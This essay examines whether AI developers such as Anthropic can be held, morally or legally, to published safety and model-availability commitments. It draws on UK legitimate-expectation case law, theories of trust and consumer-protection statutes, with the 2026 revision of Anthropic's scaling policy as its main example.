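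Vitale's answer is to look at whether the promisor was trustworthy instead of whether the claimant trusted. To trust a promisor, on this account, is to expect them to keep the promise out of goodwill and competence. Goodwill means making best efforts, both to avoid promising too much and to do what one has promised. Competence means having and using the relevant knowledge and skill. An official who breaks a promise for a sufficient reason has betrayed nobody's trust. The argument then runs:

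1. Government works well only if people cooperate with it, and they cooperate more readily with officials who deserve their trust.
2. Officials deserve trust only if they make their best efforts to keep their promises and can justify breaking them.
3. Courts make officials more trustworthy by holding them to that standard.
4. Courts should therefore require officials to keep a promise or justify breaking it.

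The premise about cooperation concerns government, and the premise about courts depends on a court having power to review the promisor. But the standard of best efforts and justification could apply to anyone who makes promises. Vitale draws it partly from philosophers who wrote about trust and promising in general.

Applying the argument from trust to developers requires showing that something other than good government depends on trust. Governments, rival companies and prospective employees make decisions based on what a developer says it will do about severe risks, and they can do so sensibly only if its statements are reliable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this had made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and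 governments.

### Responsibility for an expectation

The philosopher Alexander Brown gives an account in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* that comes closer to covering private companies. He considers an expectation about what a public agency will do legitimate if and only if the agency had already taken on the role of deciding the matter and was responsible for creating the expectation. In his example, the agency that decides on public funding for school rebuilding leads a school to expect the money. Because the school has no real option but to take its lead from the agency, it can reasonably argue that the agency ought to fulfil the expectation it created.

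On this argument, if a body decides matters that affect people's important interests and leads them to expect a particular decision, it has a prima facie obligation to fulfil that expectation. A pressing public interest can outweigh the obligation. The claimant need not have made a contract with the body or promised anything in return.

The decision-maker is usually a public body, and Brown wrote the theory for public administration. But Brown adds that legitimate expectations could also apply to a private organisation with a similar role, though private law might make this unnecessary. An AI developer does decide on its own when to train, release or retire a model.

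Brown thinks a body can create an expectation inadvertently through its past conduct, negligently by failing to warn people that a practice is about to change, or intentionally, as when it makes a promise. An expectation created inadvertently can only be one of fair procedure. Brown also suspects that the duty to warn applies only to government, since people do not usually blame businesses for changing course without notice. The account therefore works best for developers' express promises, and gives much less help to someone who assumed a model would stay available only because earlier ones had.

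Warnings can also defeat a claim of legitimate expectations. In 2015 the EU's General Court rejected a claim by Italian investors in Greek government bonds, who had expected the European Central Bank to keep accepting the bonds as collateral. The Bank had spoken only in general terms and had said plainly that it did not control the conditions the investors were counting on. Brown reads the case as a finding that the Bank was not responsible for the investors' expectations. A developer that had reserved the right to revise a policy could likewise argue that it was not responsible for users' expectations that the policy would stay the same, unless it had encouraged people to disregard that clause.

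Watson (2010), in *Clarity and ambiguity*, bases the doctrine on the responsibility that a promisor voluntarily assumes, treating the promise as a social convention. On this basis, the promisor need not be a public body. But there is also no reason to treat a developer's promise differently from other private promises, only some of which are enforceable in private law.

### Developers as private rule-makers

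Whether the doctrine extends to developers therefore depends heavily on what kind of power they have. Scholars of social media have argued for years that a company can govern people. In *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor reviewed the terms of service of fifteen of the largest English-language platforms and found that every one gave the owner broad, unfettered discretion. Suzor would judge such rules by rule-of-law values, including whether they are "relatively stable", and observes that these values are alien to the contract law that governs the terms.

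*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a similar point about AI. Without public authorisation, developers write the "constitutions" and safety rules that affect what people around the world can say and do through their models. Abiri also draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people who design and deploy such systems owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to determine that the power over them is legitimate. Abiri's own concept of legitimacy is sociological, based on whether people accept power as rightful. People may reject a developer's authority even if the developer hasn't wronged them, so Lazar's claim about what developers owe supports the present argument more directly.

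*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that private power of this kind most threatens people's rights when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. These conditions apply unevenly to commitments on model availability. Most people whose chatbot disappears can find another good one, but a business that has built its software around a single model may face real costs, and some GPT-4o users plainly saw no substitute.

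The case for holding developers to their published commitments is stronger when those commitments concern safety. A customer who dislikes a revised safety policy can cancel their subscription, but that won't protect them if someone uses the developer's model to make a biological weapon. People who have never been customers face the same risk and cannot opt out of it either.

Users also have little say in whether developers change their commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated AI companies' voluntary commitments against six requirements from political theory and judged that they failed four, including accountability and non-domination. Non-domination is the philosopher Philip Pettit's principle that nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Rost's main example is Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, when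 no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Rost made the ratings alone and accepts that others could reasonably rate borderline cases differently. Outside scrutiny has grown since, including METR's review of part of a Risk Report, but Anthropic's board still decides whether to change the policy.

People may not even learn what a developer has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. When a developer published an account of its revision, a reader relying on that account could not have identified 64 per cent of the material changes. For 30 per cent, the account did not mention the type of commitment affected. Excluding newly added commitments, three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. In one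 case, Google DeepMind deleted a numerical example (a doubling) from its threshold for AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so these percentages are less certain than they look. Two other models recoded a sample, and their overall rates were within a few percentage points of Zhu's, but their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part.

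### The 2026 revision as a breach of trust

Critics of Anthropic's February revision rarely argued that the company had to pause simply because it had said it would. Mowshowitz writes that essentially no one holds that view, and thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitment, but also thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that a good reason for breaking a promise does not spare whoever breaks it the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took much the same position. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it and that the company was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

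Much of the critics' complaint concerned how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When one critic said the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called the criticism lazy. In a reply to a post by Holden Karnofsky, Habryka wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

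Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the revision, pointing to Anthropic's power to revise the policy and its published warning that other developers' conduct might lead it to do so. But he accepted that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". On Brown's account this concession is important because an expectation is legitimate only if the promisor was responsible for it. The published warning still counts in Anthropic's favour, but less so if employees were telling people to treat the policy as binding.

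Anthropic also seems to have gained from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, alleged that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in part. He said the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that many statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, which he called poor judgement. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such commitments worked so that governments would write them into law. Anthropic still invites people to judge it by its pledges, and reports on its Transparency Hub how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments".

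Thomas added that from January 2025 staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0. Four months later Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the pause rule. If the company already expected to abandon the rule, its failure to say so resembles what Brown calls negligence. But Thomas said the decision wasn't made at any single point, and Mowshowitz received confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently".

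Some people had never believed the pledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in it. Such open distrust could defeat a claim under Reynolds's theory, but it would make no difference under Vitale's, where the test is whether Anthropic behaved as a trustworthy promisor would.

### Can a promise to everyone be owed to anyone?

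A promise usually has a recipient who can insist on it or release the promisor from it. The public as a whole can do neither, so a developer that publishes a pledge to the world may seem to owe it to nobody.

Under public law, a person can rely on a promise made to the public at large. Mrs Finucane could rely on the promise ministers made to her even though they had also made it publicly. In the *Greenpeace* case of 2007, which Vitale discusses, the court held the government to an assurance in a White Paper that it would not change its policy on nuclear power without the "fullest public consultation". The government had not given that assurance to Greenpeace in particular.

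The Hong Kong scholar Benny Tai saw a difficulty for theories based on trust. If the point is to preserve public trust, a promise to many people should deserve more protection than a promise to a few, yet courts protect small groups more readily. Vitale replies that the size of the audience doesn't affect whether the promisor is trustworthy. It matters because a promise to a few people is more likely to be clear and more reasonable to rely on.

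A safety pledge also has identifiable beneficiaries, even if there are many. Anthropic promised to pause in order to protect people from catastrophic harm, and each of those people has an interest in whether it keeps that promise.

But *Greenpeace* concerned a promise to consult, which the government could keep for everyone without giving up its freedom to decide. A developer can likewise publish one explanation for everyone. If a single objector could force the developer to pause, the order would also affect everyone who preferred the new policy or had no view. So the size of the audience is a much stronger objection to enforcing the pledge than to requiring reasons for changing it.

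### Wrong, justification and enforcement

Someone who says a developer should be held to its pledge may mean that the developer wronged people by breaking the pledge, that it owes them a justification, or that a court should make it keep the pledge. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The claim to a justification has the most support. Vitale thinks taking a promise seriously includes being ready to justify departures from it, Lazar thinks those who hold this kind of power owe the public an explanation, and Brown's prima facie obligation requires a reason strong enough to outweigh it. None of these arguments requires users to prove a loss or show that the original promise was wise. Anthropic did explain at length why it had given up its unilateral commitments. But Zhu distinguishes between justifying a revision and listing what changed, and Anthropic's account left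 out, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, so people relying on that account could not assess the reasons for that change.

The absence of an explanation does not by itself settle whether a developer has wronged anyone. Vitale holds that breaking a promise for a sufficient reason betrays no trust, so whether the 2026 revision betrayed trust depends largely on how good Anthropic's reasons were. But promisors should also show goodwill and competence when they make promises. If Anthropic promised more in 2023 than it could reasonably expect to deliver, it may have wronged the people who believed it, even if it was right to change course later. Habryka's and Mowshowitz's criticisms are closer to this complaint than to the claim that Anthropic should have kept the old policy. The complaint is strongest for people who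 made serious decisions because of the pledge, such as taking a job at the company, and weaker for a user who never read it.

Brown goes further and argues that an expectation keeps a "residue" of legitimacy even when a body is right to disappoint it. The body may still owe something less than performance, such as prompt notice, an apology or compensation.

None of these arguments is enough for a court to enforce a developer's commitments. Judges often decline to enforce promises even against public bodies. In *Bibi* (2001), the London borough of Newham had promised two families secure housing within 18 months because it misunderstood its legal duties. The Court of Appeal accepted that the families had a legitimate expectation, but ordered the council only to reconsider their applications with that expectation in mind, because allocating scarce housing was a political choice.

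Vitale attributes this kind of restraint to the limits of judges' legitimacy and competence. The concern about overriding elected authorities mostly doesn't apply to a developer, because nobody elected the company. Competence is still a problem, because a judge asked to enforce the 2023 pledge would have to decide whether a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, which even developers and outside evaluators find hard to judge. The judge would also need legal authority to review the company's decision, which a moral argument about trust or power cannot supply.

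## The case for leaving developers free to revise

UK public law almost certainly gives judges no power to review a developer's change of policy. People who want developers to remain free to revise their commitments can cite this limit. They can also argue that even public bodies may usually change their policies, that safety rules go out of date, that enforcing commitments might discourage developers from making them, and that unhappy users can leave.

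### Why a developer would probably fall outside judicial review

Courts decide whether a body is open to judicial review by looking at where its power comes from and what it does with that power. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). City institutions appointed most of the Panel's dozen or so members, and the Bank of England appointed its chairman. The Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies whose takeover bids it policed. But it wrote the code for those bids, ruled on alleged breaches, and could in practice shut offenders out of the market, because the Stock Exchange and the Department of Trade and Industry would act on its findings. When Datafin, a bidder, challenged one of its rulings, the Panel argued that courts could review only bodies that drew their power from legislation or the royal prerogative.

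The court disagreed, although it found nothing wrong with the ruling itself. Sir John Donaldson thought there were possibly only two essential conditions: "a public element, which can take many different forms", and a body whose power did not rest solely on the consent of the people subject to it. The Panel met both because the government had chosen to build its regulation of takeovers around the Panel's code instead of writing detailed rules of its own. Lloyd LJ added that the source of a body's power is often decisive, but in doubtful cases a court should also consider the nature of the power.

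Sir John also pointed out that "self-regulation" can mean two different things. People may hold themselves to stated principles because they think it right and perhaps also in their long-term interest, or a group may use its collective power to force itself and others to obey a code, as the Panel did. A developer's safety framework looks like the first kind. Its usage policy does restrict customers, but they accept it by contract.

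Later courts have read *Datafin* cautiously. In *Aga Khan* (1993), the Court of Appeal refused to review a decision of the Jockey Club, which then ran British horse racing. According to Laffan (2015), in *Sport, public/private law, and a judge waxing lyrical*, the court accepted that the state would probably have regulated racing if the Club had not, and that people in the industry effectively had to agree to its rules. It still held that the Club was private in origin and drew its power from contract. Sir Thomas Bingham, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, thought the Club's powers were in many ways public but "in no sense governmental". Hoffmann LJ, quoted in LawInSport's *How public law principles balance the power of sports governing bodies*, said that "the mere fact of power, even over a substantial area of economic activity" was not enough.

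Even choosing a prime minister may not count as a public function. In 2022 the news company Tortoise Media registered a tortoise, two overseas nationals and a fictional person to vote in the Conservative Party leadership election that Liz Truss won. It asked the party nine questions about the security of the process, and the party refused to answer. Two High Court judges held that the party was not exercising a public function and was not open to judicial review, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Tortoise Media Limited v Conservative and Unionist Party*. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's claim, which by then was mainly about the meaning of "public function" in the Human Rights Act. Trueblood (2025) argues in *An injustice in the law of information rights* that the courts have taken the wrong approach.

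Not all the cases reach the same result. In *Beer*, a trout farmer challenged a private, not-for-profit company that had excluded him from its farmers' markets in Hampshire. The trial judge, whose reasons appear in the Court of Appeal's *Hampshire County Council v Graham Beer T/A Hammer Trout Farm*, found a public element in the decision, even though the company had no statutory role and the government had not made it part of any system of control. In the same case, the test of whether a decision has a sufficient public "element, flavour or character" was called "very broad, not to say question-begging", as quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux*.

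A commercial developer would nevertheless probably fail the test. Private investors fund it, it sells a product, and its power over customers comes from contract. It also has considerable power over everyone else, but under *Aga Khan* that is not enough on its own. The best counter-argument is that governments have begun to rely on safety frameworks. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice as signs that governments now expect developers to publish them. But the Takeover Panel regulated others, and a developer that publishes a plan because a regulator requires it does not. A developer might be open to review if it took over a government function, as a private psychiatric hospital is when it detains patients under statutory powers, but that would not make revising its own safety policy a government function.

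### Does the legal boundary settle the moral question?

Judges have also distinguished legitimate expectation from estoppel, the most similar doctrine in private law. The main authority is the House of Lords' *East Sussex County Council, R v.; Ex Parte Reprotech (Pebsham) Ltd* (2002). The council had put a waste treatment plant up for sale, and a potential buyer wanted to know whether it could generate electricity there without further planning permission. The county planning officer thought it could. In 1991 a committee resolved to relax a condition on night-time machinery, subject to noise controls, but nobody made the formal application needed for a binding answer. Reprotech bought the business for £5.7 million and later argued that the council could not go back on what its officer and committee had indicated.

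The House of Lords rejected the claim. Lord Hoffmann thought everyone knew that an officer's helpful opinion was not a binding decision, so Reprotech would have failed even against a private party. He also thought it unhelpful to bring estoppel into planning law, because estoppel concerns what individuals have said or agreed, while planning decisions affect neighbours, other authorities and the wider public. He accepted that legitimate expectation resembled estoppel, but called the resemblance "no more than an analogy", because a remedy against a public authority must take account of the people the authority serves.

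If judges refuse to use a private-law rule against a council because it has public duties, they have little reason to use the doctrine of substantive legitimate expectations, which is built around those duties, against a company that has none.

The best reply is that these cases settle where courts apply the doctrine, but not whether its moral reasoning applies only to the state. Lord Hoffmann himself wrote that public law had "absorbed whatever is useful from the moral values" underlying estoppel. Those values concern what people owe to those they have led to rely on them, and they applied to private parties first. *The Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*, an academic article, notes his warning but still explains the public doctrine using a distinction familiar from private law, between protecting reliance (making good what someone lost by believing a promise) and protecting expectation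 (giving them what they were promised).

Lord Hoffmann's reason for separating the two also favours public bodies. A council may sometimes disappoint the person it misled because it has to protect everyone else. A company that revises a promise in order to save money has no such excuse. The reply therefore succeeds as an argument about what developers owe, but it gives users no remedy. They would have to find one in private law or persuade a legislature to create one.

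### Public bodies can usually change their policies

Even if courts treated a developer exactly like a government department, users would still lose most of their claims, because departments are normally free to abandon a policy, as *Bhatt Murphy* shows.

Home Secretaries had made discretionary payments to victims of miscarriages of justice since at least 1905. From 1988 there was also a statutory compensation scheme, but the discretionary scheme covered some people the statute left out, including many who had won their appeals within the normal time limit. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), the full judgment in *Bhatt Murphy*, the Home Secretary ended the discretionary scheme on 19 April 2006 with immediate effect, except for applications he had already received. On the same day, the official who assessed compensation cut the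 rates for claimants' legal costs, which had been some three to five times higher than the new ones.

Three people who had instructed solicitors but had not yet applied to the scheme challenged its closure, and six firms of solicitors challenged the new rates. Neither group had received any notice, and both lost. Moffett explains in *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* that Laws LJ required a specific undertaking to a particular person or group that the policy would continue, and that its effect had to be "pressing and focussed". A policy with no end date was not such an undertaking. Laws LJ applied a similarly strict standard to the solicitors' claim to notice or consultation, which failed because nobody had expressly promised them either.

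Laws LJ thought protected expectations had to be exceptional because public authorities must use their wide discretion in the public interest, and often have to balance opposing interests. They need to decide "the content and the pace of change". He called their freedom to remake policy an entitlement and "in truth, a duty". He thought a court would obstruct that duty if it made them keep every policy that somebody had come to count on.

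The High Court's May 2026 decision in *EBA v Secretary of State for Defence* shows how far this reasoning can go. The claimant, an Afghan man, said that his son had served in a unit that worked closely with British special forces, and that the Taliban had murdered his son in 2023. On 3 June 2025 government lawyers told his solicitors that he could apply for relocation to Britain under a scheme for people at risk because of such work. The solicitors began gathering evidence, but on 1 July ministers closed the scheme without notice, and the government refused to consider an application from him.

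His lawyers conceded that nobody had promised him notice. They relied instead on a convention that changes to the immigration rules take effect 21 days after ministers put them before Parliament. But ministers had departed from that convention in at least seven of 17 recent sets of changes, so Males LJ found no practice clear enough to amount to a promise. Even if there had been one, he would have accepted the government's justification that a last-minute rush of mostly ineligible applications could have delayed help for people already in the queue and in danger.

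If the law gave this man no claim, it would be surprising for it to give one to a subscriber who preferred last year's safety policy. A developer can also argue that a private company, which has no duty to the public, should have more freedom than a minister to change its policies.

That last step is weaker than it looks. Laws LJ gave public bodies room to change policy because they have a duty to serve everyone. A company has no such duty, so it needs another reason for the same latitude, such as its ownership of the business or the benefits of letting firms experiment. Those are respectable reasons, but they carry less weight against someone to whom the company made a promise. The claimants in *Bhatt Murphy* and *EBA* also had no express promise that the policy would continue. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause said how the company would act in future, which makes it more than an existing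 policy.

Males LJ also said at the outset that the court was not concerned with the morality of closing the scheme without notice. Ministers had spoken of a "debt of gratitude" to Afghans who had helped Britain, and whether they had honoured it was "a political and moral question, not a legal one". A developer that wins the legal argument can still face the political and moral question of whether it has honoured its promises.

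### Safety policies have to change

Anthropic has a practical reason for wanting freedom to revise its safety policy. It explains that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks unaided. The company had deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards more capable models would need.

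Anthropic also found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

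Holden Karnofsky was concerned that a rigid rule can distort a company's judgement of whether its model is dangerous. If a company must stop work once it finds a dangerous capability, it comes under pressure to declare that its model lacks one. The evidence is unclear, and the people weighing it work for the company and have colleagues whose work one answer would set back by months. They may resolve each doubt in the company's favour while believing they are being fair. The public then gets neither the pause nor an accurate account of the risk. Under a looser policy, the company can admit that a model is dangerous without having to shut down a large part of its business.

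The record gives this argument only limited support. Anthropic may have found it easier to tell investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because meeting it no longer required security against state-level attackers. But a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to be frank with investors. Anthropic says that under the older policy, when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The argument predicts the opposite, although Anthropic could afford those safeguards and a pause would have cost far more.

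The main reason for making a commitment at all weighs against Karnofsky's concern. A company needs no promise to do what is already in its interest. The promise matters when keeping it becomes difficult, and if the company can drop it at that point, other people have learned little from it about how the company will behave. Anthropic had wanted its policy to work as a "forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of training and launching models. Anthropic says this worked, because the policy pushed it to build better filters to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It hopes that public goals will have the same effect, but a team that misses one only has to explain itself and is not barred from launching, as it was when it missed a launch requirement.

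A developer could also deal with biased judgement by having an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The developer's staff would then have less opportunity to reach a convenient answer, and the commitment could stay in place. However, the evidence would be no clearer, and an evaluator that depended on the developer for access might feel some of the same pressure.

The need to update a policy also justifies only some revisions. Anthropic gave three reasons for its rewrite: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the first clearly reflects improved scientific knowledge. The others concern what governments and competitors were doing and how burdensome the old promise would have been. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the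 highest level of security "currently not possible". Nobody should have to do the impossible, but the 2023 policy called for a pause when safeguards weren't ready.

### Would enforcement lead developers to promise less?

A company that knew a court might enforce its commitments would have lawyers review them before publication, and it might then publish less or replace "we will" with "we aim to". Companies would have a reason to hedge under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, because a claimant needs a promise without relevant qualifications. In *EBA*, ministers had said they would update Parliament on their plans to close the scheme, and the court found that statement too unclear to support any expectation of notice.

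Enforcing one company's pledges could also make other companies reluctant to publish their own. Anthropic hoped its first policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. They might have been slower if they had thought they were accepting a legal obligation.

Direct evidence for this prediction is thin. Privacy policies seem the closest comparison, since US regulators have for decades treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. But the law requires many companies to publish a privacy policy, so they cannot respond to enforcement by saying nothing. Vague wording in those policies could come from fear of enforcement or a wish to keep using the data.

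AI developers' own conduct is also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind hedged its framework from the start and Anthropic softened its commitments in 2026, though neither company faced a threat from the courts. Criticism and rising costs may be enough to make developers soften their promises, in which case legal enforcement would strengthen that tendency. Or the companies may have hedged regardless, in which case enforcement would change little.

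The risk to a developer would depend on the remedy. In *Datafin*, the Takeover Panel warned that judicial review would bring tactical lawsuits and paralyse the market during a bid. Sir John Donaldson answered that the courts could normally let the Panel's decisions stand, review them afterwards and declare any errors so that the Panel did not repeat them. A developer would have less reason to avoid making pledges if it risked only a public finding that it had broken one, rather than an order to stop training.

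Fewer promises might even be an improvement. Oliver Habryka complained that Anthropic should never have published a policy it could not keep, and people who took jobs because of the pause pledge would have been better off with a modest, true statement. But fewer promises would also mean losing ambitious pledges that do some good before they fail, as Anthropic's seems to have done. On present evidence, the risk of discouraging promises is a good reason to prefer mild remedies, but it is too speculative to justify ruling out every remedy.

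### Can users simply leave?

Miss Coughlan could not move to a competing health authority, but a user who dislikes a developer's new terms can cancel and sign up elsewhere. A developer that keeps breaking its commitments should therefore lose customers. If that protects users enough, they do not need a doctrine designed for people who cannot avoid dealing with the state.

Judges treat being unable to leave as strengthening a claim, but it is not enough to establish one. Lloyd LJ thought review of the Takeover Panel was appropriate partly because the City was "not a club which one can join or not at will" and companies had no alternative but to come to the market. Racing professionals also had little choice about the Jockey Club, but *Aga Khan* went against them.

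Users can reasonably respond to many changes in a chatbot by switching to another one. Someone who uses it to draft emails can switch in minutes, though they would lose some saved conversations and familiar habits. The threat of losing customers can also make a developer change course quickly, as OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o in August 2025 suggests.

Switching is harder for a business that has built software on a particular model through the API. It has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and check that the new model does not fail in unfamiliar ways. A firm in a regulated industry may also need fresh approval. Anthropic's notice period before it retires a model reduces this burden but does not remove it. For people attached to GPT-4o itself, no other model was a replacement.

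Leaving also helps only if another developer makes a better commitment. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors did, so a customer who wanted an unconditional pledge could not get one by switching between them.

Users also need to learn of a change to a commitment in time to act. A person who learns of new data terms after a developer has trained on their conversations can close the account but cannot remove those conversations from the model. Anthropic dropped the assurance of continuity in version 3.0 without saying so, so a customer who had relied on it had no obvious reason to start looking for another supplier.

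## The case for relying on contract, consumer law and disclosure statutes

A customer who learns of a broken commitment too late to switch supplier may still have a legal claim. Contract law makes businesses keep promises that form part of a bargain, consumer law penalises misleading statements, and since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If these rules protect people well enough, nobody needs to extend the public-law doctrine of legitimate expectations to private companies, and the House of Lords did not harm users by keeping public and private law separate in *Reprotech*.

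Legislatures and judges designed the rules of contract, consumer law and disclosure for companies, so a claimant who relies on them does not have to show that a developer resembles a government department. But each rule protects particular people from particular kinds of wrong, and revising a pledge may not be one of them.

### Statements that become part of the contract

English contract law ordinarily enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return. A promise to the public can qualify. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised £100 for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill had used the remedy as the company asked and caught influenza, so the Court of Appeal made the company pay. Someone who merely reads and believes a safety framework has no contract with the developer, because the developer did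 not ask readers to do anything in return for its commitments.

Subscribers have a contract, and section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* can add terms to it. Under that section, a contract to supply a service to a consumer includes as a term "anything that is said or written to the consumer", by the trader or on its behalf, "about the trader or the service". This applies only if the consumer took the statement into account when deciding to enter into the contract or when making a later decision about the service.

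The words "about the trader" make the section unusually broad. The government's explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* give the example of a trader's commitment to pay its workers the minimum wage, which concerns how the business behaves rather than what the customer receives. A pledge to test models for dangerous capabilities, or to withhold a model until it is safe, looks like the same kind of statement.

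Only consumers can use section 50, so a company that builds software on a developer's API has to rely on its own contract. A consumer has to prove that the trader made the statement to them and that it influenced a decision. Few subscribers have read a frontier safety framework, and a developer could argue that it wrote the document for regulators and researchers. Sam Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before GPT-4o's retirement is a better basis for a claim, because it was about the service and some subscribers may have kept paying because of it. They could argue that 15 days' notice was not "plenty", though the word is vague and a court would have to decide how much notice it required.

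A revision clause gives the developer its best defence. Under section 50, a voluntary statement is subject to "anything that qualified it" that the trader told the consumer on the same occasion, and a revision clause in the same policy probably counts. According to the explanatory notes, a trader can otherwise change the effect of what it said only if the consumer agrees or the information itself shows that "the particular potential changes envisaged" may happen. A subscriber could argue that a bare right to amend is too general because it does not warn of any particular change, but the separate allowance for other qualifications makes that argument harder to win.

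The clause must also be fair. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a trader alter the contract unilaterally without a valid reason stated in the contract. An exception covers open-ended contracts where the trader must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave, so many monthly subscriptions could qualify.

A subscriber who won would probably not recover much. If the broken statement concerned the service, section 54 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lets the consumer demand repeat performance or, failing that, a price reduction. If it concerned only the trader, the statutory remedy is a price reduction. According to the notes on remedies under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, the consumer may claim one even if the breach did not make the service worth less, as when a trader breaks a promise to pay the living wage. A person who chose a chatbot for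 its maker's safety pledge would therefore not have to show that the chatbot had got worse. But even a full refund of several months' fees is a small sum. A court can in principle order a trader to perform its promise, but it is hard to imagine one stopping a company's training runs at the request of one subscriber.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer that drops a pause rule before its models reach the danger threshold has not yet broken the rule. Contract law partly addresses this through *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), which allowed a courier to sue at once when his employer cancelled the engagement before the work was due to start. That rule applies only if the abandoned promise was important enough to justify ending the contract, and a court might well doubt that a pause rule was that important to a chatbot subscription.

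### Changing or withdrawing a model

A chatbot subscription could count as a service, digital content, or a mixture of the two. For digital content, section 40 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* allows a trader to make changes if the contract gave it that right. The changed content must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as the trader described it. The trader may improve or add features within those limits.

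Parliament let companies update software without every customer's consent because, according to the explanatory notes on this part of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, some customers would refuse and many versions of the same software would stay in circulation. The notes add that a court can still assess the clause permitting changes for fairness, and that the consumer has to prove any fault.

A claim about a retired model would depend largely on how the developer had described the subscription. If it sold access to GPT-4o by name, a customer could argue that the product no longer matched its description once that model was gone. If it sold access to a changing selection of its best models, the customer would have agreed to replacements. Someone who finds the new model colder or less pleasant to use would have trouble showing that it was of unsatisfactory quality.

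The time limit also favours the developer. A consumer has six years to sue, and the law counts them from when the trader first supplied the content, even if the claim is about a later change. In theory, a consumer could already have lost the right to sue over a change if the developer makes it more than six years after first supplying the content.

### Codes of conduct and misleading statements

British consumer law also regulates what traders say, whether or not their statements become contract terms. Under section 226 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a trader commits a misleading action if it claims to comply with a requirement in a code of conduct but does not. This applies only if the code gives the trader "no discretion" over the requirement and compliance "is capable of being verified". The breach must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision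 about the product that they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying or keeping it.

The Act defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who choose to be bound by it". The 2023 White House commitments, which many companies adopted, fit that definition better than a policy one company wrote for itself. The word "traders" does not necessarily exclude a single company's policy, because the plural normally includes the singular in British statutes, but a company that can rewrite its policy at will may not be bound by it.

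Anthropic's promise of at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model meets the two tests well, since the company has no discretion over the minimum and anyone can count the days. The old pause rule, though it sounded firm, does worse because it had an exception for competitors' conduct and outsiders could not easily compare a model in training with the safeguards around it. Goals that a company will merely "strive" to meet would almost certainly fail. A revision clause matters here because a developer that has openly withdrawn a requirement no longer claims to comply with it.

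Other parts of the Act do not depend on a code. False information about a trader can be a misleading action, and so can true information presented misleadingly. A trader can also mislead by omission if it leaves out information the average consumer needs, or puts it where they are unlikely to see it. Quiet revisions, such as Anthropic's unannounced removal of its assurance about continuity of service, fit that description fairly well. It would be hard to show, though, that an average consumer needed that information to decide whether to subscribe.

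One narrower duty in the Act might cover a departure from a published commitment. A trader that invites people to buy must tell them if its current arrangements for performance differ from its published ones, unless this is already apparent. Omitting this information is unfair whether or not it affected anyone's decision, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirms in its guidance on *unfair commercial practices*. A developer that advertised 60 days' notice but in practice gave 30 would be at risk. Testing a future model for weapons knowledge is much less clearly part of the "performance" of a chatbot subscription.

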